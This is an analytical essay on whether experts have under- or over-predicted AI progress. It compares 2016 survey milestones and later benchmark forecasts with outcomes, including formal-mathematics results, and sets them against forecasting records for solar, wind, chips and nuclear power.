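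Two errors also cancelled out in the total. Respondents had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance by the cut-off, and AI reached four of them: sorting long lists, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. The four it missed all involved games or robotics: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and folding laundry. AI also reached six of the 24 milestones that respondents had given less than a 50% chance. Five of these involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining its moves in a game. The sixth was making a video of a scene from a new angle.

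Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. A general reluctance to expect progress would have made the dates too late in all four fields. Some of the delay in games may also reflect a lack of effort. Respondents were predicting what a well-resourced laboratory could do if it tried, but few laboratories had much reason to spend a year working on Angry Birds.

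Each date also came from only a few people. Zhang and colleagues list answers from 14 respondents about laundry folding, who expected a 50% chance of reaching the milestone in anywhere from one to 100 years. The median was 5.5 years, but another 14 people could easily have given a different median.

### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, within 15 years, and a 50% chance within 35 years, or by 2051.

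AI reached this milestone in December 2025, after nine and a half years. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the start-up's program, AxiomProver, received the problems from an official supervisor as each part of the exam began. It solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The survey set no time limit, so the four late solutions count.

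*LEAP* (2026) presents a second system that solved all 12 problems and reports that a third, Numina-Lean-Agent, did too. By contrast, two models that had to write complete proofs without feedback from a checker solved none, even with 128 attempts at each problem. The system around a model therefore mattered a great deal, but the model did not have to be a specialist in mathematics. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, access to a different proof checker, and it proved ten of the 12 on its own. Its training data ended in May 2025, so it could not have memorized the solutions.

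Zhang and colleagues list 18 people's forecasts for the Putnam milestone. About three-quarters of them put a 50% chance of reaching it more than 11 years away, and one said 1,000 years.

Another milestone was to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The median respondent put a 50% chance 50 years away, in 2066. Ten years later, AI was producing such proofs in large numbers:

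- By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system, accompanied by articles that people had written, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).
- In June, the best model correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.
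- In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-created mathematics, according to Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several independently written programs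 had checked the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

These results go far beyond what a top journal requires, but they do not quite meet the milestone. Its full wording, which AI Impacts reproduces, requires AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis more than 160 years ago, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Researchers also give Axiom's system the problems it solves. The 722 papers are good evidence for "routinely", but choosing worthwhile theorems without human help is a separate ability. The date of 2066 could still be right only if AI took another four decades to gain that ability, which now seems very unlikely.

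### The ten-year forecasts in December 2026

Levermore scored only the answers that gave dates. Other respondents gave the probability that AI would reach each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the ten-year period ended in mid-2026. The median ten-year probabilities for the 32 milestones add up to 12.9, so these respondents expected AI to have reached about 13 of them by then.

The people who gave dates were more optimistic. For 28 of the 32 milestones, their median date for a 50% chance was at most ten years away. Rounding their forecasts down as Levermore did gives an expected total of about 18. Grace and colleagues combined both groups' answers and found that respondents thought 20 of the milestones were more likely than not to be reached within ten years.

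By December 2026, AI had reached at least 12 milestones: the ten on Levermore's list, the Putnam competition, and the high-school essay, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2023. The true total is probably higher, because Levermore judged milestones such as translation and telephone banking before the latest chatbots existed. A total of 12 would be close to what respondents who gave probabilities expected, and well below what those who gave dates expected. If the total is instead 18, both groups' expectations look reasonable or slightly low. The count therefore still does not show that respondents generally dated milestones too late.

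The table gives a selection, with dates and probabilities from different respondents.

| Milestone | Year of 50% chance | Chance by mid-2026 | What has happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Reached in 2019 | Alexander |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Not reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 55% | Not reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
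| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Reached in 2023 | Alexander |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Reached in 2021 | Alexander |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Reached in 2022 | Alexander |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | Not reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | Not reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
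| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | All 12 problems solved in December 2025 | Axiom |
| Routinely devise and prove top-journal theorems | 2066 | 5% | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with human guidance | Lean and Mathlib communities |

The dates for Angry Birds and laundry were too early, even if those milestones have been reached since 2023. The 2023 grading cannot show whether the Lego and running forecasts were right, because respondents had dated both to 2026. In mid-2026, Brooks observed that no robot could yet cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home, which suggests that robotics still lags far behind language and mathematics.

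A milestone involving computer games is harder to judge. It required AI to play a randomly chosen one as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of practice, and respondents also dated it to 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's series that puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special test setup. These environments are much simpler than many commercial games, so the result suggests that AI is close to the milestone but doesn't prove that it has reached it.

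### Do the errors now lean one way?

The errors differ by subject in both direction and size. For language and code, most of the dates that missed were about four or five years too late. The date for the Putnam competition was 25 years too late, and the error for theorems will probably be several decades. In games and robotics, the dates that the 2023 gradings showed to be wrong were only a few years too early. The dates for hard intellectual work, which matter most for AGI, were therefore mostly too late.

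Part of this lean comes from the calendar. Nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2066 was too early, because 2066 has not arrived. All the large errors that could have appeared by 2026 are in one direction. A fairer check is to ask how surprising the early successes were given the stated probabilities. Respondents gave each of the two mathematics milestones a 5% chance by 2026. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be

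0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

The two mathematics milestones are clearly not independent, since the same advances made both possible. If one always came with the other, the chance of both would be 5%, so mathematics is better treated as a single one-in-twenty surprise. Because respondents dated more than a dozen separate kinds of task, one surprise of that size does not prove a bias.

Even unbiased forecasters would probably have made their worst "too late" errors on the longest forecasts. If guesses contain random error, the shortest forecasts will include many that were too short, and the longest will include many that were too long. The 2016 answers fit this pattern fairly well. Angry Birds had one of the shortest forecasts and took longer than expected, while the Putnam competition had the second longest and took much less time than expected. HLMI also had a long forecast, but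 its definition covers every task, so random error is not the only reason for the length.

### Forecasts from 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the range forecasters had considered likely. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should land above the median as often as below it, and in the top tenth of the range one time in ten. Across all the questions, he found no evidence of bias.

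Separating the questions by type changed the result. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though chance could explain that. Prieto doubts that all these measures are good indicators of progress in AI. The computing questions, for example, concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

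These forecasts may reflect changes of mind after 2019, because Prieto scored the forecast that stood when each question closed. Some of Metaculus's best forecasters, along with AI safety experts, answered a separate set of the site's questions in late 2019 and early 2020. Their forecasts also showed no bias on the 34 questions with known outcomes, but that is too few to compare questions about benchmarks with those on other subjects.

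The errors became much more one-sided in 2021. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. MATH contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

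Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than the forecasters', although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and argued that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as more scale. Forecasters who accepted this would have expected a low score.

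Steinhardt learned quickly from the mistake and showed no lasting reluctance to update, at least about benchmarks. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges, slightly below his median for MATH and somewhat above it for MMLU. The researchers who responded when the 2016 survey was repeated in summer 2022 did not adjust in the same way, but most of them had probably never had a forecast scored.

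Later in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. Over four months, the participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first results.

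| AI result | Chance according to superforecasters | Chance according to AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 maths olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to get full marks (Chen 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

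All four forecasts were too low, but all four concern language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The same people overestimated progress on other technologies. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall further by 2024 than it did, and superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. A general belief that technology changes slowly would have led them to underestimate progress on those questions too.

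Both groups in the tournament also expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. The Planned Obsolescence post predicted that the largest run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025, as Cotra had also assumed in 2020. According to a commenter who went through the tournament's report, the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. If so, the experts set aside some of their own knowledge and deferred to people with better forecasting records on other subjects.

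### More recent forecasts

By the end of 2024, forecasters with a strong interest in AI were doing better on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most of them had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with those from Steinhardt's contest. Its last column gives the share of the actual rise that forecasters expected:

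share expected = (forecast − starting value) / (outcome − starting value).

A share below 100% means that they expected too little progress.

| Measure | Forecast made | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 2021 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 14% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 2021 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 54% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | About the end of 2024 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
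| OSWorld (simple computer use) | About the end of 2024 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | About the end of 2024 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | About the end of 2024 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | About the end of 2024 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | About the end of 2024 | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

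These people were unusually likely to expect rapid progress, yet they missed more than half of the revenue growth. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

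Progress has continued to surprise forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents forecast the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had happened within three weeks. Someone at Anthropic could have foreseen this, since the model must have existed before METR tested it.

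A forecaster who is right about the near future isn't necessarily right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the questions about 2025 than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still give a long timeline if they think the benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. A researcher in 2016 could therefore have judged the milestones well and HLMI badly, or the reverse.

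### Lateness without memories of the winters

The timing of these errors does not fit a bias from the AI winters very well. The 2016 milestone forecasts are the only set here made entirely before 2020, and the next closest are the questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Neither set was too late overall. Forecasters began to underestimate benchmark results badly in 2021 and 2022, when the winters were further in the past and deep learning had had more successes. This is closer to what Massey and Wu found in their urn experiments, where people reacted too slowly when change was fast and its signs were clear.

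The people who were most often late, Steinhardt's forecasters and the superforecasters in the tournament, specialized in prediction rather than AI, so they had the least reason to remember an AI winter. If professional memories were the main cause, AI experts should have been later than these outsiders. In the tournament, the AI experts were earlier on all four AI results. They also gave an earlier date for "advanced AI", a single system able to pass a demanding Turing test and several other tests. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, though only nine AI experts answered.

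But outsiders can know the history without having lived through it. The arguments for long timelines that Hadshar collected from the tournament's teams include the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI and the failure of some predictions by Kurzweil and others. So old disappointments probably influenced superforecasters' dates for advanced AI to some extent. They are a much less likely reason for expecting 13% on a mathematics test one year ahead, because nobody in the 1960s or 1980s had made a famous promise about anything similar.

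## Whether experts underpredict fast-improving technologies outside AI

Many of the people who underestimated AI's benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 were experienced forecasters who had never worked in AI. Perhaps people are slow to foresee rapid progress in any technology. The AI winters would not have influenced energy analysts, so if they also underestimated progress in solar panels and wind turbines, there is less need to invoke the winters to explain long AGI timelines.

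### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, is the usual example. In 2010 it projected the world's solar power capacity in later years. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the projection with the outcome in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| End of year | Projected in 2010 | Installed | Installed ÷ projected |
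|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 GW | 222 GW | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 GW | 710 GW | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 GW | 2,383 GW | 12.1 |

In 2017, the world passed the 294 GW of solar capacity projected for 2030. The IEA puts capacity at the end of 2025 at about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

Most of the later error came from the growth rate. In the projection, capacity grows by 14% a year from 2015 to 2020, 12% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 8% a year after that. Actual capacity grew by 26% a year in the first period and 27% a year in the second.

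The projection was a scenario based on policies that governments had adopted or announced by 2010, so part of the gap reflects later policies that the IEA had not tried to predict. But commercial analysts, whose forecasts were not limited in this way, were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic, and according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), it installed 605 GW in 2025.

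A journal study of the IEA's yearly outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarizes, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were far too low. Total demand changes slowly, so this is what one would expect if the IEA's analysts generally forecast well until something starts growing fast.

The IEA is increasingly known for consistently underestimating solar, and *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) describes a new book on the subject. But solar's growth may now be slowing. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast to about 3,600 GW of new capacity between 2025 and 2030 (*IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, pv magazine, 2025). A year later it forecast the same amount for 2026 to 2031 (*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That is 600 to 720 GW a year, depending on whether both end years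 count, which is not much more than was added in 2025.

This time the solar industry's own forecasters are cautious too. SolarPower Europe, a trade association, expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in more than 20 years, mainly because of policy changes in China (pv magazine, *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025*, 2026). Someone who raises every solar forecast because of the IEA's past underpredictions could now overestimate installations.

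### Two simple trend models

An analyst who wants to avoid personal judgment can extend a technology's past record. Two rules are common. Moore's law was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form it has the cost of a technology fall by a constant percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt).

If μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, which is close to the record of solar panels since 1980.

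Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has the cost fall by a constant percentage each time total output doubles:

cost = a × x^(−b),

where x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever produced. If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.80, a fall of 20%. The scaling laws for neural networks have the same form, with training data, model size or computation in place of output.

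The two rules agree whenever total output grows exponentially. If it grows as e^(gt), then μ = b × g. With output growing by 30% a year (g = 0.26) and the same b, the cost falls by about 8% a year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that output grew roughly exponentially in almost all of 62 technologies. The rules therefore predicted costs almost equally well, with Wright's slightly more accurate. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

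*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the fullest test of Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one, they started from a past date, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to check.

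The errors grew with time about as fast as their theory predicted. In its simplest version, the expected squared error (in logarithms) is proportional to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from having estimated the trend imperfectly. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error grows about ninefold.

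Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in these forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend. Technologies as a group therefore did not consistently improve faster than their past trends, so if fast progress regularly surprises experts, the most likely reason is that they expect slower progress than the trend implies.

Using a trend model still takes judgment. *The structure of technological learning* examines machines that make hydrogen from water and finds that equally defensible versions of Wright's law give very different future costs, even with the same percentage fall per doubling. The forecast depends, for example, on whether experience in one country lowers costs in another.

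### Experts against the trend

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared both trend rules with surveys in which experts had estimated future costs. It checked forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies, made no more than ten years earlier. The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the rules' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

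But the models were too pessimistic as well. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, reports that the models' middle forecasts were above the real cost for five of the six technologies. Experts who had extrapolated past trends would therefore still have overestimated these costs, but by less than they did. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, with new policies and market forces lowering several costs at once. If so, the five misses are not independent evidence. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior researcher on the study, also cautioned that it covered one period and a set of related technologies.

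Some forecasts that governments relied on were much further from the trend. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, by Way et al. (2022), energy modellers assumed solar costs would fall 2.6% a year, when the real rate was about 15%. Over ten years, costs would fall to 77% of their original level at the first rate and to 20% at the second.

Batteries seem to follow the same pattern. Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson calculated in 2015 that the cost of electric-car batteries had fallen by about 14% a year since 2007, and that the leading manufacturers were paying much less than earlier studies had reported. Ten years later, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many cost projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

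The record for wind power is more detailed because researchers surveyed experts twice. In 2015 Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 specialists about the cost of wind electricity for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. The median expert expected it to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. By 2019 it had already fallen by 28% to 36% on land and by 28% to 49% at sea. The typical expert had given the cost on land less than a 10% chance of being that low.

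Cheap loans and steel, which the experts had been told to ignore, account for only a small part of the gap. Governments also began to award contracts by auction, which forced developers to compete on price, and turbines grew faster than expected. The experts thought a typical North American turbine would grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. American turbines achieved 44% of that growth in the first 31% of the period.

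Extending the trend would not have helped much. Before 2014, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but over the next five years it fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Some studies showed offshore costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so a trend model would probably have predicted further rises. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to start falling, but not so fast.

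The 140 experts surveyed in 2020 put the cost in 2050 at about half of what the first survey had predicted. But they expected costs to fall from the lower cost in 2020 by percentages similar to those in the first survey. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that even their optimistic scenario had costs falling by only 38% to 53% by 2035. Keeping the old rate of progress need not be a mistake, because the rate they implied for wind on land fits the long-run record, and the rapid fall in costs after 2014 may have been unusual.

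The most accurate of the 2015 experts tended to expect lower costs and to give wider ranges, while the type of organization they worked for made no difference to their accuracy. Even the people with the most to gain from wind power weren't optimistic enough, though one might have expected them to be too optimistic if optimism were mainly a way to promote their own industry.

### Computer chips and DNA

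Moore's law in its original sense has outlasted many predictions of its end. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected the trend only to 1975. In 2003 he gave a talk titled "No Exponential is Forever: But 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!" In 2016 the chip industry forecast in its own roadmap that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. Manufacturers have continued to fit more transistors on a chip, partly through the vertical designs forecast in the roadmap.

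The pessimists were right about the clock speed of processors, which levelled off in the mid-2000s after rising for decades. Someone who had predicted "the end of Moore's law" for 2005 was wrong about the number of transistors, but clock speed was the measure that most computer buyers noticed. The cost record is clearer. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years.

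DNA sequencing improved even faster, at about 57% a year over 13 years. Rapid improvement alone doesn't show that experts underpredicted it, and there is no survey of their expectations to compare it with. One public forecast came from the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, planned to finish in 2005 and announced completion in 2003, only two years early. But the methods of the time could not sequence some repetitive stretches, about 8% of the genome, and researchers did not publish a full sequence until 2022, 17 years after the planned date.

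### Exponential-growth bias

One explanation for forecasts that are too low is exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps growing by a constant percentage. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asking what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not improve their answers.

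Solar power shows how quickly the two ways of extending a trend separate. Capacity was 222 GW in 2015 and 710 GW in 2020. A straight line adds the same amount again by 2025:

710 + (710 − 222) = 1,198 GW.

An exponential multiplies by the same factor again:

710 × (710 / 222) ≈ 2,271 GW.

The real figure was 2,383 GW, so the exponential was about 5% too low and the straight line about 50% too low.

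The IEA's 2010 solar projection was close to a straight line in its later years, with 17 GW of new capacity a year in the early 2020s and 19 GW a year in the late 2020s. But its analysts understood compound growth and worked with detailed models, so they probably didn't make the same error as Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants. They may have been cautious partly because they feared ridicule. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar had achieved one. In 2017, Yudkowsky described the same fear among AI researchers.

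Expecting exponential growth to slow is not always a mistake. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency among the reasons costs might stop falling as they have in the past. Tripling solar capacity again by 2030 would require adding nearly 4,800 GW in five years, far more than the IEA now forecasts for the period to 2031. The numbers in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study were not constrained by factories, grids or governments, so participants had less reason to expect a slowdown.

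Experts may also understand what makes a technology easy to improve but be poor at turning that knowledge into a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which specialists rated how complex each component was and how much it had to be adapted to each site, instead of estimating future costs. The researchers then used past cases to convert these ratings into rates of improvement. For solar panels, wind turbines and solar thermal plants, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83% to 100%. However, the researchers tested the method on costs that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

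### Technologies that experts expected too soon

By contrast, forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power. For several decades, their estimates of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond note from earlier work. Electricity from new American reactors became two or three times more expensive over the period they plot, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. Both technologies found their first practical uses in the late 1950s. Someone who assumed then that experts underestimate every new energy source would have been right about solar power but badly wrong about nuclear power.

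Fusion has fallen short of predictions for even longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. It took until December 2022 for a laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction produced.

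Supersonic passenger flight arrived late and then failed commercially. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde and aimed for airline service around 1970, but passenger flights began in January 1976. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes by the late 1960s, but only 14 entered service, with two airlines, and the last one stopped flying in 2003. The engineers' date was about six years too early, but the market forecast was much further off. In the 2016 AI survey, researchers forecast only when AI would reach certain capabilities, not how widely it would be adopted.

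A magazine's regular predictions are a less selective sample. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had announced. Only four had sales above $10 billion by then, compared with eight technologies the magazine had not picked, three of which had sales above $100 billion. Its editors had expected too much from most of their choices and had missed bigger successes elsewhere. Sales are a demanding test, though, because a technology can work well and still have a small market.

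The participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in carbon capture and hydrogen. Whether forecasters underpredict progress depends heavily on the technology.

### Which cases people remember

This makes selection a serious problem. Suppose experts expect each of 100 technologies to become 10% cheaper every year. Half get 5% cheaper each year and the other half get 15% cheaper, so the forecasts are right on average. The faster half change whole industries, and people later write books about them. Experts underestimated every technology in those books, even though their forecasts had no overall bias.

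Even the careful tests use cases selected partly with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no clear improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave out. Meng and colleagues needed technologies with both expert surveys and cost records, and researchers are more likely to collect both for technologies that attract investment.

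So a forecast depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar. Of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, five became cheaper by at least 30% a year, and none of the others by more than about 11%. Four of the five were electronic hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes), and the fifth was DNA sequencing. AI runs on electronic hardware, which is a reason to put it in the fast group. But AI also needs other things, and a sceptic in 2016 could have replied that those had no comparable record.

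Scoring a large collection of old forecasts might avoid selection, but Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much this way in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which covers predictions at least ten years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines," and he asks whether a machine that could do well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Few forecasters had stated a probability, and it was often unclear how much incentive they had to be accurate. There was usually no simple alternative forecast, such as a trend line, to compare with a correct forecast and judge how difficult it had been.

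The scoring could also go wrong. A study commissioned by Muehlhauser treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990 was marked wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, even though the forecast was fairly close to the actual 1990 figure of 58.5%. Another forecast in the collection correctly predicted that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but stories about experts' long-range predictions seldom include that kind of success.

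The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts avoids most of these problems. Experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years ahead and about 16 points for events mostly three to five years ahead. People forecasting outside their own field did about as well. Tetlock had almost no results for forecasts ten years ahead and none for 25 years ahead, so his study is little help in judging how much to trust a 2016 forecast about 2061.

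### From costs to AGI

A solar panel has a price per watt, and analysts have recorded it for decades. Farmer and Lafond put it at $0.82 in 2013, falling by about 10% a year. Anyone who wanted to know when it would be half as much could calculate ln 2 / 0.10, or about seven years. AGI is a threshold, and in 2016 nobody knew how far away it was on any scale. If AI still had to improve by a factor D on some measure that grows g-fold a year, the wait, calculated as for Cotra's forecast, would be

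T = log D / log g.

Suppose a forecaster expects threefold growth a year when the real rate is tenfold, an error as large as some of those in energy. If D is 1,000, correcting the rate shortens the wait from about six years to three. If D is a trillion, the wait falls from 25 years to 12. The correction halves the wait in both cases, but at either growth rate the wait is four times as long if D is a trillion as it is if D is 1,000. The energy record is evidence about the growth rate, g, but not about D.

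This pattern is therefore more useful for predicting AI's inputs and its scores on particular tests than for predicting when AGI will arrive. Effective compute can be measured and has a historical record. Cotra underestimated how fast it would grow, and many forecasters likewise underestimated benchmark scores. The pattern doesn't always hold even for these measures, because OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute led many people to overestimate growth.

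Faster growth in compute also does not mean equally fast growth in ability. Buyers of solar power benefit directly when its price halves, but the scaling laws of 2020 linked compute only to a model's error, not to the work the model could do. Even an exact forecast of compute would have given no good way to calculate when a machine could do every task.

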